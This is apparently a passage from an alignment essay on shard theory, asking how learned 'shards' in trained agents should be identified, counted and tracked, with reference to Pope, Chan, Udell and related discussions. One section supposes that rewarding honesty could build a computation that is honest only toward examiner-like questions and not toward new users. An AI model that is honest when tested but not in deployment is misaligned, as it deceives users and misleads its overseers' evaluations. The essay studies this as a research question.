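### Making one criterion basic

One response is that a single criterion determines what counts as one shard, and the others are only evidence. Similarly, a metal is gold if its atoms have 79 protons, and its colour and weight just help us recognize it.

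Pope and Turner's definition and the one in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* come closest to making history the basic criterion. Neither covers cases where context or causal role conflicts with history, so the idea that context and causal role are only evidence is a reconstruction.

History explains why the criteria often agree. Rewards for juice mostly occur when juice is present, and they strengthen whatever led to the juice, so they tend to build computations with similar triggers and effects. But rewards act only by changing the weights. Once the weights are fixed, a past reward has no further effect, unlike gold's protons, which continue to determine its colour. If history were basic, two agents with identical weights but different histories could have different shards, even though the difference would not affect their behaviour.

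Making context the basic criterion avoids that problem, but then the child might acquire a new shard just by learning a new word for sweets. Causal role handles the growing circuit better, but making it basic would first require deciding whether having the same effect or being separately removable matters more.

### Requiring all three to coincide

CHAI's summary of the theory mentions all three features as conditions for a computation to be a shard, not for two computations to be the same shard. The requirement that two computations match in history, context and causal role to count as one shard is a reconstruction, and nobody in this literature seems to have defended it.

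When all three criteria agree, as in the juice example, the number of shards doesn't depend on which criterion a researcher prefers. But they might rarely agree in a trained network. If a shard had to meet all three, the reaching circuit would stop being the same shard as its triggers widened. The cup circuit wouldn't count as a single shard because it has a mixed history, but nothing in the network divides it into two. An agent could then make most of its decisions through learned influences that belonged to no shard.

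Requiring agreement on only two of the three criteria leads to a contradiction. Suppose computations X and Y share a history and a context but have different effects, while Y and Z share a context and an effect but have different histories. Then X and Y are the same shard, and so are Y and Z, but X and Z are different shards because they share only a context. Merging shards whenever their overlap passes a threshold failed for the same reason.

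### Letting the purpose decide

The remaining response is to use different criteria for different jobs. Someone designing a training programme wants to know which computations a given reward will produce, so they would group computations by history. Someone about to put the agent in an unfamiliar house would group them by context, to predict which ones will be active there. Someone who wants to remove a habit would group them by causal role, to predict what will change if they edit the network.

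Williams and colleagues' pluralism about decompositions supports this general approach, and so does Leask and colleagues' advice to choose a dictionary size that suits the task. But matching these three criteria to these three jobs is a reconstruction.

But aligning an AI involves all three jobs at once. Someone might argue that rewarding an agent for honesty builds an honesty-shard, that this shard will be active when the agent meets new users, and that the agent will therefore be honest with them. If we identify the shard by history in the first step and by context in the second, the two steps may refer to different things. The rewards might have built one computation that responds to any question and another that responds only to questions like the examiner's. Both would belong to the honesty-shard by history, but only the first would help with new users.

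A pluralist can answer that researchers should measure how far the groupings overlap. They could find the computations that rewards for honesty strengthened, check which of them are active with new users, and then ablate those to see whether honesty suffers. If the same computations meet all three criteria, the argument is sound for that agent. If they don't, the researchers have learned where their training failed to generalize. Pluralism is therefore the most workable response for now, provided that anyone who says "shard" specifies how they identified it and keeps to the same criterion throughout an argument.

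### The same shard, years later

Widening triggers also make it hard to follow a shard through training. Suppose a circuit responds to 10 kinds of scene and starts responding to one more each month. The overlap between its triggers in one month and the next (the Jaccard index again) is always at least 10/11, or about 0.91. After 30 months it responds to 40 kinds of scene, and its overlap with the original is only 10/40, or 0.25. If shards count as the same when their triggers overlap by at least 0.9, the circuit is the same shard from each month to the next, but after 30 months it is a different shard from the one it was at the start.

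Philosophers of personal identity have a standard fix for this kind of problem. An old general may remember nothing of his childhood, but he remembers being a young officer, and the young officer remembered being a boy. On this view, the chain of overlapping stages makes him the same person. A circuit could persist in the same way, through a series of small changes. It could also outlast the reward that formed it. As *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* notes, if someone replaces the reward function with one that never gives reward, some algorithms leave the policy unchanged, so the agent behaves exactly as before.

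Chains don't help when a shard divides. Someone could copy a network and train one copy with juice and the other with biscuits. The sweet-seeking shard in each copy would have an unbroken chain back to the original, but the two would soon differ, so they can't both be identical to it. A shard could also divide inside one network if a general circuit for sweet things gradually split into two specialized ones. Derek Parfit argued that when a person divides in a thought experiment like this, how the later people are connected to the earlier one matters much more than whether either of them *is* the earlier one. Shard theorists could take the same view and draw family trees of computations, as biologists do for species, but they would have to give up some ways of talking about shards.

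### Claims that need no count

The claim that reward shapes context-dependent influences on decisions doesn't require a rule for counting or following shards. To test it, researchers could train two agents identically, except that one gets juice only in the kitchen and the other gets it everywhere, and then compare how often each looks for juice in the garden. The result would be informative however many shards were involved. Chan's 2022 summary lists nine theses, including one that also needs no such rule, which is that the reward function is a poor description of what a trained agent aims at.

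Pope's case for optimism about alignment doesn't depend much on counting shards either. On AXRP, Filan asked what shard theory in particular contributed to that optimism. Pope replied that it shows that learning by prediction combined with learning from reward is the type of process that can produce real values. He didn't think shard theory alone could offer much more, since some humans are evil and a theory that ruled this out would be wrong about humans.

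His own research project at the time did not track shards. He planned to hold many automated conversations with a model before and after further training, group them by the behaviour they showed, and look for groups that had become more common. If 80% of the conversations in a group that showed fondness for geese came from the retrained model, the training had probably made it fonder of geese. This method can reveal changes nobody had thought to check for, without anyone having to find the part of the network responsible, though someone still has to choose how to group the conversations.

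In the same interview, Pope said he preferred to picture people and models as moving between goals, with some thought or input triggering each move. He said that goals don't belong to a whole model or to a region of the brain. While he was speaking, for example, he was trying to explain himself well and not look stupid, rather than choosing each word for its effect on the long-term future. This picture fits the view that shards are passing influences much better than the view that they are lasting members of a mind.

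Some claims require us to distinguish between shards, but not to count them exactly. Filan mentioned people who keep Oreos out of reach because they know they would eat them. Pope explained this as a conflict between influences that are active during abstract thought and others that become active at the sight of an Oreo. This explanation requires at least two influences with different triggers, but the exact number doesn't matter.

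Comparing networks is harder because it requires a way to match values across them. Chan's list includes a thesis that can only be tested this way, that an agent's values depend heavily on the path its training takes but relatively little on the network's architecture. Chan gave an example in which researchers could match parts because they had worked out the algorithm that small networks use for a kind of clock arithmetic. The networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies. Four one-layer transformers, trained on the same data from different random starts, relied on different frequencies. Three used four frequencies and one used three, while a two-layer network of another type used up to 50. Researchers can compare these networks by listing their frequencies, but nobody has a comparable list of parts for values.

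### Bids, bargains and takeovers

Shard theorists often say that active shards "bid" for plans. Whether the number of shards matters then depends on how the bids combine, and Chan noted that the theory doesn't specify this. If each bid adds to an action's logit, the number doesn't matter, because one shard that adds 2 has the same effect as two that add 1 each.

How we count shards does matter in a toy model that Chan used to explain how some shards could lose influence. Each shard has a score, and a softmax over the scores gives the probability that the agent follows each shard. Suppose a health-shard has a score of 2 and a candy-shard has a score of 0. The agent follows the candy-shard about 12% of the time. If we instead count chocolate, toffee and liquorice as three shards with scores of 0, the agent chooses candy about 29% of the time. We could remove the difference by lowering each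 of the three scores by about 1.1, but only if we already knew that they were parts of one shard. Chan's main point holds on either count, because the chance of candy falls below 0.02% if the health-shard's score rises to 10.

Udell's account of coalitions depends much more on individuation. He describes large, intelligent shards as players in a negotiation. For example, a student turns down a prestigious law school because success there would strengthen an egotistical shard, and the student's other shards use their combined influence to prevent this while they still can. This explanation requires separate players with their own interests, and the players must last, since the shards that block the move are protecting their own future influence. Someone who doubts that shards last could say more simply that the student dislikes egotism and expects that success at the school would make them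 more egotistical.

Udell himself thought the research programme as a whole would probably not pan out. A commenter on a shorter version of his account doubted that sophisticated game theory takes place between shards in the brain, or that an AI would preserve its values through coalitions, and suggested that there might instead be one shard that plans for consequences, or many that merge into one. Pope said on AXRP that he used to expect shards to make every mutually beneficial trade, but had come to think that this would take far too much computation, because the agent would have to predict all the contexts in which each shard might be active. He still described human values as more like negotiated coalitions than a single final objective.

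*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes a proposed bargain that divides the future among shards according to each one's chance of winning an open contest. If the strongest shard would win, a friendship-shard of strength 6 would beat a juice-shard of strength 4. But if friendship is really two shards of strength 3, juice would win unless those two combined their strength. The terms of the bargain would therefore depend on the number of shards, which nobody knows how to count.

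The claim that some shards take control from others raises the hardest questions about identity. In Chan's summary, this might happen when a health-shard steers a person away from the sweet shop, so the candy-shard is never active there, never gets reinforced, and gradually loses influence. But the person still has to recognize sweets to avoid them. Suppose the health-shard takes over the circuit that detects candy and uses it to turn the person away. That circuit has the same triggers as before, and it formed because of sugar, but it now has the opposite effect on decisions. The candy-shard is gone if we identify it by causal role, but much of it survives inside the health-shard if we identify it by context. Chan was unsure whether agents become more coherent through something like a power grab or through shards merging and reconciling, and both descriptions could fit this case.

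People who discuss the theory have not settled what remains after the more goal-directed shards seize power. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a discussion from March 2026, one participant was confused about whether the theory is meant to hold only until then or afterwards as well. Under Chan's summary, another reader had argued that even a unified agent would still consist of shards, because its planning and judging would use the same learned computations. The two may disagree only about what to call a shard.

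The answer would matter for one of the theory's most hopeful claims. Udell suggested that if training gives an AI some shards for human values alongside many alien ones, the human-value shards will be "our representatives on the inside" and will bargain for what people care about. Suppose that during this bargaining, a shard that cares about people comes to affect decisions only where no other shard objects. By history it is still the shard that training produced, and it may have changed only through an unbroken series of small steps, but it may no longer do what its designers wanted. To rely on it, they would need to know that its effect on decisions had lasted, which they could not learn by tracing its origin.
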